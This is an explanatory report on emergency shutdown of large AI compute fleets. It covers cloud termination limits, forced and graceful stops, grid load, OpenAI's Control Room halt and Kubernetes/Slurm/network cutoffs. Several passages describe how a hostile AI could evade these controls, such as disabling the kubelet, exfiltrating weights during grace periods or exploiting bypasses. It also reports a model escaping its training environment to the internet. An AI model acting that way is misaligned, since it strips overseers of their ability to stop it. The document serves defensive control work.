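After a machine stops, the provider has to remove the customer's data before renting out the hardware again. It erases the memory of the server and its GPUs, wipes the local disks and tests the equipment. On a bare-metal server, it also has to check the firmware (the software built into the components), because the last customer had direct access to the hardware and could have altered the firmware. The customer's job has already ended by this point, so the cleanup doesn't count toward the time to stop a fleet.

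Cleaning up a machine can easily take longer than stopping it. AWS's p5.48xlarge has eight local disks of 3.84 terabytes each. Overwriting them in parallel, at an assumed three gigabytes a second each, would take about 21 minutes. AWS encrypts these disks and destroys the keys when the instance ends, which makes the data unreadable almost immediately, but other kinds of clean-up have no such shortcut. Microsoft says that even a force-deleted Azure machine can keep its network hardware address for up to ten minutes.

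AWS's Capacity Blocks show how much time a provider allows for stopping and cleaning machines combined. A Capacity Block reserves GPU machines for a fixed period, after which they go to another customer. Blocks end at 11:30 UTC. AWS says it starts terminating the machines 30 minutes before then, or 60 minutes for UltraServers, and uses this time to clean up the instances. Customers receive an automatic notice ten minutes before termination starts so that they can save their work, and they don't pay for the last half hour.

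The 30 minutes is a safe allowance for handing over hardware, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AWS could make that hardware idle. One organization can reserve at most 256 instances in Capacity Blocks for any date, well within the default burst of 1,000 terminations, so API limits don't explain why the period is that long. AWS has to shut down the operating system, deal with stuck machines and clean the hardware in that time, which probably also includes some spare time. The longer period for UltraServers suggests that a rack-scale system takes more work to prepare for the next customer, though AWS doesn't give the reason.

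Because blocks share an end time, AWS also regularly terminates many GPU machines together. If 20 customers in a region each have a block of 64 instances ending on the same day, 1,280 terminations start at 11:00. AWS doesn't publish how many machines it terminates together or how long they take to stop.

### Choosing between a forced and a graceful stop

A graceful stop relies on software inside the machine, which an operator may not be able to trust in an emergency. Google Cloud says that it runs shutdown scripts with full administrator rights on Linux, and that anyone with the necessary permissions can add a script to a running instance. During the grace period, which a forced stop skips, a hostile program with those permissions could copy a model's weights elsewhere. At ten gigabits a second, one machine can send 150 gigabytes in two minutes and 375 in five.

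The main cost of a forced stop during training is lost progress. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can resume. If a job saves one every *c* hours, a forced stop at a random moment loses *c*/2 hours of work on average. On *A* accelerators, this comes to:

lost accelerator-hours = *A* × *c*/2

Stopping 100,000 accelerators that save a checkpoint every ten minutes loses about 8,300 accelerator-hours of work on average. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, that is about $25,000, which is little compared with the possible cost of a serious incident. A false alarm loses the same amount of work, plus the time to restart the fleet.

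A graceful stop avoids this loss only if the job starts saving a new checkpoint when the shutdown signal arrives and finishes in time. A 15-terabyte checkpoint takes 150 seconds to write at 100 gigabytes a second. This fits within Azure's five minutes but not Google Cloud's two. The job should keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, because a machine that loses power partway through the write may leave an unusable file.

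Logs may matter more than training progress after an incident. In a technical description of the skip option, reproduced in an AlmaLinux software update, AWS warns of data not yet written from memory to disk, interrupted disk operations and skipped shutdown scripts. Linux normally holds new file data in memory for up to about 30 seconds before writing it, so a forced stop can erase the last half minute of a machine's local logs, which may be the part investigators most want to see. Developers can avoid most of this loss by continuously sending logs to a separate service that the AI can't alter.

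Neither kind of stop preserves the contents of memory, which could show what a program was doing when it was stopped. Google Cloud can suspend a virtual machine and save its memory to disk, but doesn't support this for machines with GPUs. An investigator would have to copy the memory while the machine was still running. The operator could leave one or two machines on for this purpose, cut off from the network, if the risk was acceptable.

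The operator can preserve network disks by stopping the machines without deleting them. AWS's skip option works for stopping as well as terminating, and Azure's fast power-off also keeps the disks. File systems may need repair afterward, and AWS requires customers to check them after a forced stop. Investigators should copy the disks before any repairs, because repairs could alter the evidence.

The operator can force-stop machines running a suspect model and let those that only prepare data shut down normally. Switching from a normal shutdown to a forced one is harder, because AWS may not accept a forced termination once an instance is shutting down, and Google Cloud's setting has to be in place beforehand. Before launching the fleet, a developer should decide which machines need a forced stop.

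## From "terminated" to idle hardware

A cloud API reports an instance's state from the control plane's records, which can change before or after the accelerators stop computing. A customer who wants proof that a fleet is idle also needs evidence from the machines, their hosts or their power supply.

### What each reported state proves

When AWS first lists an instance as "shutting-down", the operating system may not have received the shutdown signal yet, and a training job can keep computing until the operating system closes it. Later states are better evidence that the job has stopped, but none of them directly shows whether the accelerators are idle.

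| What the customer sees | What it shows | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| The API accepts the call | The request was valid and within the limits | Everything |
| "shutting-down" (AWS) or STOPPING (Google Cloud) | The provider has started to process the request | The operating system and any programs it hasn't closed |
| "terminated" (AWS) or "deallocated" (Azure) | The control plane considers the machine off | Normally nothing, unless the host is faulty |
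| The machine is missing from the list | The control plane has no record of it, or the list is incomplete | Normally nothing, unless the list left out its zone |

AWS doesn't publish what evidence its control plane needs from a host before it marks an instance "terminated". The reported state is probably right to within seconds on a healthy host, but it could be wrong for much longer if the host has lost contact with the control plane.

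EC2's API is also eventually consistent, meaning that a change takes a little time to reach every copy of the records, so two queries sent a second apart can give different answers. If a stopped machine still appears as "running", the operator only has to wait longer for confirmation. A list that leaves out a running machine is more dangerous, so a shutdown tool should wait until several complete lists in a row show no running machines.

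Bills don't prove that a machine has stopped, and they arrive too late to help. *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, a 2014 study of cloud billing by Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues, found that after an instance started, a charge took an average of more than six hours to appear in AWS's billing console and 2.2 days on Google Cloud, though billing may be faster now.

### Published stop times

The clearest public figures for stopping cloud machines are more than ten years old. In *A Performance Study on the VM Startup Time in the Cloud*, Mao and Humphrey timed virtual machine deletions at AWS, Azure and Rackspace between October 2011 and February 2012, measuring from the request until the machine stopped answering pings. Deletion took 3 to 8 seconds at AWS and Rackspace and 8 to 21 seconds at Azure. Machine type, disk image size and data center location made no significant difference.

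A failed ping shows that the network connection has closed, but an operating system can close its connection before it stops every program. The processors may therefore have run slightly longer than these figures suggest.

Jellinek and colleagues ran 272 small EC2 instances for about an hour each and checked their status through the API ten times a second. For each instance, they compared the last uptime the machine recorded with the moment the API first returned "terminated". The median difference was zero and the average was one second, but in the worst case the machine was still running 26 seconds after AWS had listed it as terminated. A few instances also ran about two and a half minutes longer than the researchers had requested.

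These results suggest that "terminated" is usually accurate, but a sample of 272 can easily miss a problem that affects fewer than about 1 percent of machines. In a fleet of 12,500 instances, 1 percent is 125 machines, with 1,000 accelerators in total.

In a later and much larger study, *An Empirical Analysis of VM Startup Times in Public IaaS Clouds*, Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) collected more than 300,000 startup times each from AWS and Google Cloud in 2020, but didn't report stop times. Their program tried to log in to each machine rather than rely on the providers' status information, which the researchers considered often inaccurate. It also stopped and terminated the machines after each test, so a similar experiment could measure shutdowns with little extra work.

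None of the three studies included GPU instances, and no public measurement appears to cover current ones. A machine with eight GPUs and two terabytes of memory may take longer to shut down than the small machines of 2012, although its job should end early in the shutdown.

A developer can run a drill to measure how quickly its own fleet stops. For one test, Jellinek and colleagues built a small disk image that repeatedly sent the time to an outside computer. A GPU version could also send a count of completed calculations. The last message would show the latest time at which the job was definitely running, but only the provider's host logs could show exactly when it stopped.

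### Checking thousands of machines through the API

Status queries have their own rate limits. AWS normally gives read-only calls a bucket of 100 requests, refilled at 20 a second.

A tool that sent a separate query for each of 12,500 instances would need (12,500 − 100)/20 = 620 seconds to check them all once. EC2 can return up to 1,000 instances per page, so the same check takes 13 requests. Repeating it every five seconds would use 13 percent of the refill rate.

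Certain queries that specify neither pagination nor a filter draw on a smaller bucket of 50 tokens, refilled at ten a second. Queries from AWS's web console have a separate bucket, so an operator can still look up instances there if a faulty script has exhausted the main one.

AWS advises customers to wait a few minutes before checking a machine's status. This is reasonable for routine work, but in an emergency the operator needs to find stuck machines quickly, and paged queries use few enough resources that the operator can start them immediately.

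Google Cloud limits read requests per minute for each project and region, but doesn't publish the default limit. A filtered list that leaves out more than 10,000 resources also uses extra quota, which is limited to 750,000 a minute in each region. An operator who has stopped 12,500 machines without deleting them, and lists only running machines, could request about one list a second.

Customers can also avoid most polling by having AWS's EventBridge service notify them of each change in an instance's state. These notifications come from the same control plane as the API responses, so they can contain the same errors. A tool also can't distinguish a lost notification from a machine that never stopped, so it still has to check the full list of instances at the end.

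### Evidence from hosts, GPUs and power meters

The customer can monitor software inside its own machines, and the provider can see the hosts and, in its own buildings, the power supply, but each kind of evidence has gaps.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from software inside the machine | Customer | A machine that has lost its network connection but is still computing |
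| Virtual machine processes on the host | Provider | Bare-metal servers, and hosts that the provider can't reach |
| GPU utilization | Customer, or provider with the customer's cooperation | Whether the GPU is doing useful work |
| Server power state, from the BMC | Provider | A stopped virtual machine on a server that is still on |
| Rack power | Provider or data center owner | Which machine is drawing the power, and what for |

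Nvidia's usual utilization figure is the share of time the GPU was running at least one program, so a GPU that is only waiting for data from another machine can show 100 percent. The figure disappears after termination because the software that collects it stops with the machine.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that software on a server can read a GPU's power and activity every 1 to 100 milliseconds, with the slower readings more reliable. These readings cover the whole GPU, so they can't separate one program's activity from another's. Most large providers also give virtual machines direct access to their GPUs, which makes the GPUs hard for the provider to monitor closely without the customer's help.

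Low power doesn't prove that a job has ended. During training, a GPU's power can fall almost to its idle level while it exchanges data with other GPUs or saves a checkpoint. Someone watching a power meter has to wait longer than the longest normal pause before concluding that the job has ended.

High power doesn't prove that a job is running, either. Some operators run meaningless calculations on their GPUs to keep the load steady. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that does this, generating nearly 800 watts of load per GB200 accelerator. On 100,000 accelerators, this would come to almost 80 megawatts.

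After a virtual machine stops, its server normally stays on, so the rack's power falls to the idle level instead of zero. Power may rise again when another customer starts using the server. A provider that wants a clear power reading should keep the hardware out of use until it has finished checking.

Checking a sample isn't enough to show that the whole fleet is off. If the provider inspects *n* randomly chosen machines and finds none running, it can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/*n* of the fleet is still running. In a fleet of 12,500, that limit is about 125 machines for a sample of 300 and about 12 for a sample of 3,000. The provider should therefore check every host automatically and send people only to those that don't respond.

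### Stopping part of a training job

Most large training jobs are synchronous. Each GPU does its share of a training step, then all the GPUs exchange results before starting the next one. If one machine disappears, the others soon run out of work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, 2026) reports that a normal step takes about 20 seconds, so the whole job should stall within roughly that time.

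A stalled GPU keeps running a small program that waits for the missing data, so it isn't idle. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, handles data exchange in most training jobs. In early 2024, the training framework PyTorch cut its default timeout for NCCL from 30 minutes to ten. Developers can choose a shorter one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a 60-second timeout and a separate check that detects a failure after ten seconds without a signal. The job may also end sooner if the software notices a broken connection.

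The stall may be temporary, because developers design large jobs to recover from failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs loses a machine or GPU every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes of useful training between failures, or 44 percent of the time. Meta keeps spare GPUs ready because requesting replacements from its internal cloud can take up to five minutes.

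Other companies now routinely use recovery software too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance's system identified more than 44,000 failures in three months. One job on 9,600 GPUs was doing useful training up to 97 percent of the time over a similar period. *MoFa* (2025) describes how a cluster manager can move a failed job to other machines and restart it.

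Newer designs may shorten the stall or avoid it. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into replicas of several thousand, each training on different data. If a machine fails, only its own replica has to restart. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from ten minutes to three, which would raise useful training time from 44 to 80 percent. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each group of machines extra copies of other groups' work, so that training can continue after some machines are lost. They tested the idea only in simulations, with up to 600,000 GPUs.

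The useful computing left after a partial shutdown depends on how many machines have to work together. Suppose that an operator stops a share *f* of the machines at random, and that the work runs in groups of *m* machines, each of which fails if it loses any member. Immediately afterward, the expected share of useful computing left is:

(1 − *f*)^*m*

| Machines stopped | Inference, one machine per copy | Inference, eight machines per copy | Training, 500 machines per replica | Synchronous training on 12,500 machines |
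|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 61 percent | almost none |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 92 percent | 0.7 percent | almost none |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 43 percent | almost none | almost none |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.4 percent | almost none | almost none |

If the software can regroup the remaining machines, useful computing rises again, potentially to 1 − *f* of its earlier level. If an operator stops 10 percent of a training fleet and then pauses, the other 90 percent may be working again a few minutes later.

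The order of termination matters for the same reason. AWS's default limits let an operator terminate 1,000 instances in the first second. If those instances were chosen at random from 25 replicas of 500 machines each, the terminations would almost certainly hit every replica. If the tool worked through a list sorted by replica, the same 1,000 terminations would remove only two replicas and leave 92 percent of the computing power working.

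A job that keeps losing machines is unlikely to recover, because each loss interrupts the restart. Recovery is more likely if the shutdown tool fails partway through and leaves some machines running. A smaller group of machines can also restart faster. Meta needed about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 GPUs through NCCL, but 17 seconds to reconnect 16,000.

### Stopping part of an inference service

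Copies of a model that serve users don't depend on each other, so stopping half of them removes half the capacity. The number of answers may fall by less, since a service that normally runs at 60 percent of capacity can lose 40 percent of its machines before it has to turn requests away. An operator who measures progress by how many users still receive answers could wrongly conclude that the shutdown isn't working.

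Inference servers also recover quickly, because they only have to load the model's weights and have no training progress to restore. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a restart time of less than 60 seconds for a failed server.

The guide's example is a system for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. One cluster generates the attempts, another scores them and a third updates the model. Terminating machines in the third cluster would stop the model from learning, but copies of the model in the first cluster could continue to act. If the emergency concerns what the model is doing, the operator should first stop the machines that generate its attempts.

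### The effect on the power grid

Power plants have to match demand at every moment, so a sudden drop in demand leaves them producing too much power, which can push the grid's frequency and voltage outside their normal ranges. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks would shed most of its 167-megawatt load within seconds if all its work stopped at once.

Training jobs already cause smaller versions of this problem. Choukse and colleagues describe swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts as GPUs alternate between calculation and communication. The swings are most dangerous when they match a frequency at which turbines or transmission lines naturally vibrate. A shutdown is a single drop, so resonance is less of a concern, but the drop can be larger than the swings. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* quotes Meta's engineers as saying that starting or ending a job could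 change demand by tens of megawatts, even on a cluster of 24,000 H100 GPUs.

Data centers have already dropped larger loads without warning. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) refers to several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt of data center load reportedly left the grid at once. Utility Dive reports such losses since 2022 on both the Texas grid and the grid that covers the eastern United States and Canada. In at least some cases, the data centers' own equipment automatically reduced demand in response to voltage disturbances.

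#### How Nvidia's GPUs soften the drop

Nvidia's newest systems have a feature that keeps GPUs drawing power after their work ends. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* calls the hardware a power burner. When a job ends abruptly, the burner holds the GPU's power constant in case the work resumes. If it doesn't, the burner gradually reduces the power and switches off. GB200 systems have similar controls.

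The operator can set three main values: the minimum power level, the delay before the reduction starts and the speed of the reduction. If the delay is *d* seconds, the minimum level is *P*, the idle power is *P*₀ and the power falls by *r* watts a second, the extra power lasts for:

*d* + (*P* − *P*₀)/*r* seconds

Suppose a GPU draws 1,200 watts at full power and 180 when idle, and the operator has set a minimum of 780 watts, a delay of ten seconds and a reduction of ten watts a second. The GPU then takes 70 seconds to reach idle power. Across 100,000 GPUs, the load would drop by 42 megawatts immediately and, after the delay, by one megawatt a second. The 780-watt minimum is 65 percent of full power, the level Choukse and colleagues used in a hardware test. A minimum of 90 percent, the highest setting they give for GB200, would reduce the immediate drop to 12 megawatts.

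The customer's computation has already stopped when the burner runs, although a power meter can't show this for another minute or so. The provider could instead cut power to the server, which would stop the burner too and remove the whole load at once. NVIDIA doesn't explain whether the burner keeps working if the provider ends a virtual machine by force and resets its GPUs.

GB300 power supplies also contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. At 1,000 watts, that lasts less than a tenth of a second, so the capacitors can smooth brief fluctuations but are far too small to soften a shutdown.

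Nvidia's built-in power smoothing may wear out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its service life at one to two years, depending on use, and describes Oracle's own software alternative. Choukse and colleagues, however, consider the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. One emergency stop would add little wear, but a provider that had turned the feature off to preserve it would need to turn it back on before relying on it.

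#### North American guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued an alert about data centers on May 4, 2026. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recommends seven actions to grid planners and operators. These include asking data centers for the fastest rate at which their demand might fall, and studying what would happen if customers suddenly reduced their demand. The alert also recommends that grid operators set up direct communication with data centers for emergencies.

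The alert sets no maximum speed for a shutdown. Its recipients had to report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalties for not following the recommendations. Data centers weren't among the recipients. NERC was working to register those that draw at least 20 megawatts, which would easily include a site with 100,000 GPUs. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that large reductions in load can happen within seconds and leave grid operators little or no time to react.

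According to Choukse and colleagues, a local power company may cap how many megawatts a data center can shed per second and may charge penalties if demand differs too much from the plan. Cloud customers normally don't know these terms, so the provider has to decide how quickly a site can safely shed load.

The alert could also lead to better evidence of how fast fleets stop. It recommends devices that record a data center's demand during grid disturbances, and tests of new sites at full load and with no load. If a provider timed the drop from full load to no load, it would have a physical measurement that doesn't depend on the cloud's API.

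#### When to stop a fleet in stages

Under a hypothetical limit of one megawatt a second, a site would need about 167 seconds to reduce its demand by 167 megawatts. Cloud rate limits can make a shutdown take longer than this. If one AWS account held 25,000 four-GPU instances, the first burst of 1,000 terminations would remove about 7 megawatts, and the rest would follow at about 8 megawatts a minute. But a customer who divided the same instances among 25 accounts could send all the termination requests at once.

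Terminating machines in stages works well for inference, because each copy of the model uses power independently. It doesn't work for a synchronous training job, where the first missing machine can make every GPU stop calculating. To reduce a training job's power draw gradually, the provider needs Nvidia's burner or software that creates artificial work.

A staged stop makes sense for a very large site if most of its machines pose no immediate danger. The site operator can shut those machines down over several minutes while the provider contacts the grid operator. Waiting is harder to justify if the whole fleet is dangerous. A drop of 167 megawatts is about a sixth the size of the gigawatt losses that have already occurred, though it could still strain a weak local connection. Shutting down a site the size of New Carlisle all at once would match those losses.

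After a false alarm, the provider should also take care to restart the machines gradually. NVIDIA says power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

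## Halting the workload instead of the machines

A developer can also stop an AI system by ending its jobs in software and leaving the machines on. One command can end a job that runs on thousands of machines, so the limits on terminating instances don't apply, and the developer keeps the hardware. But this works only if the software that carries out the command is intact.

### OpenAI's Control Room

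The best-documented software halt is one that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

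1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test or in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission to run.
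4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the engine refuses the request.

An AI agent needs new output from its model for each decision, so it can't choose further actions once the engine refuses its requests. But a program that the agent started earlier may keep running, because it doesn't need the model. The operator has to stop such programs separately.

The check happens when a job makes a request, so a long response could delay the halt. If the order arrives two minutes into a five-minute answer, the model would run for three more minutes before the next request. To meet the 35-second limit, the engine would have to interrupt the answer or produce it through a series of shorter requests.

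#### Why it takes up to 35 seconds

凤凰网 attributes the delay to a cache in the authorization step. The cache stores recent results so that the engine doesn't have to query Control Room for every request. If an engine has just confirmed that a job may run, it can keep accepting the job's requests until the stored result expires.

Suppose that each stored answer lasts *L* seconds and that the engines renew theirs at random times. After a stop order, the average engine then accepts requests for another *L*/2 seconds. If a job uses *n* engines, the last one is expected to stop after:

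*L* × *n*/(*n* + 1) seconds

If *L* were 35 seconds, the average wait would be 17.5 seconds, and the last of 100 engines would stop after about 34.7 seconds. The wait never exceeds *L*, regardless of the number of engines, whereas termination through a cloud API takes longer as the fleet grows. Under the default limits, terminating 12,500 instances in one AWS account and region takes 575 seconds.

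A shorter cache lifetime would speed up the halt but put more load on Control Room. If 10,000 engines each serve five jobs, they make about 1,400 checks a second with a 35-second lifetime and 50,000 with a one-second lifetime. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay and wants the halt to be immediate. Control Room could notify the engines as soon as it revokes a job, and the cache expiry would serve as a fallback if a notification got lost.

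#### What happens if Control Room fails

Control Room is designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse requests until it works again. Cloud providers, by contrast, let their customers' machines keep running when the control plane fails.

Failing closed means an AI or an attacker who disables Control Room stops the research jobs instead of freeing them. It also gives OpenAI a simple way to halt everything the system covers, since switching off Control Room should have the same effect as revoking every job. Engines with a recent cached approval would presumably continue until it expired.

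The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can interrupt all this research at once. Engineers who lose work to such faults may want to add a way to bypass the check, and a model that found the bypass could use it too. OpenAI therefore has to make Control Room very reliable, and it says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail.

This design also handles incomplete records better than termination, which misses any instance that isn't on the operator's list. An engine that requires Control Room's permission should refuse requests from any job that Control Room has no record of.

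#### Which workloads it covers

OpenAI says Control Room connects every research workload that uses inference, including data processing and sampling agents' behavior for training and evaluation. According to 凤凰网, the fail-closed protection covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

Refusing inference requests would not stop a pretraining run, because the model learns from existing text and doesn't need to generate answers. The operator would need to end the training job directly. Reinforcement learning depends on inference to generate the attempts it learns from, so it would run out of new ones soon after the halt.

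OpenAI runs its public services on a separate, more centralized system. It says it can already withdraw a model and respond to emergencies there, but the 35-second figure applies only to research. The distinction matters for the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns systems that a company offers to others.

### The incident of September 2026

On September 20, 2026, a model in one of OpenAI's training environments reached the internet. OpenAI's incident report gives this timeline:

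| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Automated alert | Within 15 minutes |
| Human review | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Run killed | 2.5 hours after the review |

Detection and review together took at most 18 minutes, so almost all the delay came after a person had reviewed the alert. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, linked the incident to US lawmakers' efforts to require kill switches. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

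API limits add little time by comparison. Under the default AWS limits, one account could terminate 181,000 instances in a region in 2.5 hours, or about 1.4 million accelerators at eight per instance. If someone had ordered a halt straight after the review and it had taken effect within 35 seconds, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes into the timeline.

A developer can lose hours because nobody orders a halt or because the order doesn't work. Automation helps with the first problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI announced on November 18, says that training now takes place without internet access and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The job therefore stops without anyone first having to decide whether the alert is serious.

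False alarms also trigger automatic halts, but pausing one job is fairly cheap. At a hypothetical price of $3 per accelerator-hour, a ten-minute pause costs $500 for a job on 1,000 accelerators and $50,000 for a fleet of 100,000, so a developer might require stronger evidence before automatically halting a whole fleet.

A developer needs to test the halt on real jobs and have a second method ready, because automation doesn't help if the halt is broken. The tool should start the second method automatically if the job is still running after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds. Otherwise, staff may spend the first hour trying to repair the first method.

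### Deleting jobs through Kubernetes or Slurm

Most developers don't have a system like Control Room, but they do have software that assigns jobs to machines and can cancel them. Many AI clusters use Kubernetes. Others use Slurm, a batch scheduler that comes from scientific supercomputing. Typical commands are:

```
kubectl delete job train-01        # Kubernetes: delete a job
kubectl patch job train-01 \
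    -p '{"spec":{"suspend":true}}' # stop it but keep its settings
scancel 48213                      # Slurm: cancel a job
```

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs software in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same machine. A large training job often has one pod per machine. When an operator deletes the job, Kubernetes marks each pod for deletion. A program on each machine, called the kubelet, signals the pod's processes to exit and kills any that remain after a grace period, 30 seconds by default. Once the kubelet confirms that the pod has stopped, Kubernetes removes the pod's record.

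The operator has to delete or suspend the job as well as its pods. If the operator deletes only the pods, Kubernetes treats this as a failure and replaces them, as a cloud's managed group does with missing machines. A hostile program with the right permissions could also submit new jobs, so the operator should revoke those permissions first.

How quickly a workload can be halted depends heavily on how the cluster is set up. In 2025, Google Cloud reported a test on a cluster of 130,000 machines in which Kueue, a job-queuing program for Kubernetes, removed 39,000 pods in 93 seconds to make room for more urgent work. At that rate, about 420 pods a second, clearing 12,500 machines with one pod each would take about 30 seconds. Pods in a real AI job may take longer to exit than those in the test.

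An ordinary cluster can be much slower because, by default, the open-source Kubernetes component that cleans up after a deleted job can remove only about 20 pods a second. Clearing 12,500 pods at that rate takes more than ten minutes, slightly longer than terminating the same number of instances at AWS. The operator of a large cluster can raise this limit, but should do so before an emergency and then measure the result.

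#### Force-deleting a pod

If a machine loses contact with the rest of the cluster, its pods can remain in the "Terminating" state because the kubelet can't confirm that they have stopped. An operator can clear them with a forced deletion:

```
kubectl delete pod train-01-0 --grace-period=0 --force
```

Deleting a Kubernetes pod with `--force` removes its record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that its processes have stopped. They may still be running, and an unreachable machine may not have received the order to stop them. Any that remain are harder to find because the pod no longer appears in the list. In an emergency, setting `--grace-period=1` without `--force` is safer, since it shortens the grace period to one second but still requires the kubelet's confirmation.

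If a Linux process is waiting inside the kernel, for example on a faulty GPU driver or a disconnected file system, even the strongest kill signal can't end it until the wait is over. If the wait never ends, the operator has to restart the machine or force it off through the cloud's API.

#### Slurm

Slurm's `scancel` command can cancel a job by its ID, however many machines the job uses. Slurm can pass the order from machine to machine in a tree, so its central controller doesn't have to contact each one directly. If every machine forwards the order to 50 others, the first round reaches 50 machines, the second reaches 2,500 more and the third 125,000 more. A job on 12,500 machines therefore needs three rounds.

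By default, Slurm waits 30 seconds between asking processes to exit and sending the kill signal. If a process survives, Slurm stops assigning new jobs to that machine and records that the kill failed. This gives the operator a list of machines to terminate through the cloud's API.

Slurm can also suspend a job, which freezes its processes and preserves their memory for use as evidence. The frozen processes can't give the GPUs new work, but a GPU keeps running any program it has already started. A program waiting for data from another machine could keep its GPU busy indefinitely.

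### Cutting network access

If an AI is attacking outside computers or copying its weights elsewhere, the most urgent step may be to cut its network access. The accelerators can keep computing, but the AI can no longer reach outside computers through that network. Speed matters because, at ten gigabits a second, one machine can send out a terabyte of weights in just over 13 minutes.

The number of API calls depends on where the operator makes the change. AWS has firewall rules for individual machines, called security groups, and others for a subnet, which is a section of the customer's network that can contain thousands of machines. Moving 12,500 instances one at a time into a security group that blocks all traffic would take at least 12,500 calls. Under AWS's general limit of an initial 50 calls and then five a second, that would take more than 41 minutes. Instances like the p5.48xlarge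 would take longer because they can have up to 32 network interfaces, each with its own security groups.

If all the machines share a security group, an operator can change its rules with a few API calls. But AWS may let open connections continue, including one that is copying out a model's weights. Subnet rules apply to each packet separately, so they interrupt open connections too. An operator whose fleet is in a few subnets can use these rules to cut off every machine with a few calls.

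Subnet rules don't affect traffic between machines in the same subnet, so a training job can continue until it needs something from outside the subnet, such as more data or a place to save a checkpoint. To stop the job as well, an operator can block traffic between the machines, which stalls synchronous training. A model that fits on one machine can still run there, but it can't send its answers to anyone.

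Isolation can also cut off the people responding to the emergency. It can block the network path the operator needs to cancel jobs through Kubernetes or Slurm, and it can stop logs from reaching outside storage. The rules should leave open a narrow path for job control and logging that the AI must not be able to use. The operator can still terminate the machines through the cloud's API, which doesn't need a connection to the customer's network.

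A fail-closed system like Control Room works well with isolation. If an engine on an isolated machine can't renew its authorization, it should stop producing output when its cached approval expires. A developer could trigger this by also blocking the path to the authorization server.

Isolation also does not stop copies of the model that are already running elsewhere, or prevent someone from using stolen passwords from another network. It may fail during the same control-plane outage that prevents termination.

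### How these measures compare with termination

| | Termination | Refusing inference | Deleting jobs | Cutting network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for thousands of instances in one account | 35 seconds or less at OpenAI | Seconds to minutes | A few API calls if the machines share subnets |
| Coverage | Every instance the operator lists | Jobs whose engine checks for permission | Jobs that the scheduler manages | Traffic that the rules apply to |
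| Undoing it | Launch new machines and reload the work | Restore the job's permission | Restart from a checkpoint | Restore the old rules |
| Evidence that survives | Network disks, depending on their settings | Memory and disks, unless the job crashes | Disks, but not the job's memory | Memory and disks |
| Cooperation needed | Provider | Customer's inference software | Customer's scheduler and machines | Provider |

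Refusing inference and deleting jobs are also more selective than terminating the machines, which stops every job that uses them. If ten research jobs share a group of inference machines, the operator can stop the suspect job and let the other nine continue.

A mistaken software halt is also easier to reverse. A developer who terminates a fleet by mistake has to launch the machines again, and another customer may have taken the GPUs by then. If the developer only deleted the job, they still have the machines and can restart the job from the last checkpoint.

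Stopping the workload can destroy evidence even when the machines stay on. Deleting a pod also deletes its temporary files and, soon afterward, its local logs, so the operator should copy these first or rely on logs stored elsewhere. Kubernetes also has an optional autoscaler that, by default, removes a machine after ten minutes without work, so an operator who wants to examine the machines has to turn it off.

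Termination's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the customer's software. The provider can force off a virtual machine even if an AI has taken over its operating system. An AI with that much control could block a Kubernetes stop command by disabling the kubelet, or run a copy of its weights on an inference engine that doesn't check for permission. The provider would also have to use termination or network isolation if the customer refused to cooperate, since it normally has no access to the customer's job system.

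Software halts and termination can also fail for different reasons, so it helps to have both. If each has a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 percent of cases. The failures won't be independent if both tools use the same sign-in service or run on the same cluster, so the developer should keep the termination tool and its credentials outside the fleet.

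An operator facing an immediate danger can send the software halt and cut network access at the same time, then terminate any machines that don't confirm the halt. If the AI may have gained control of the machines themselves, their confirmation proves little, and the operator should start forced terminations without waiting for it.

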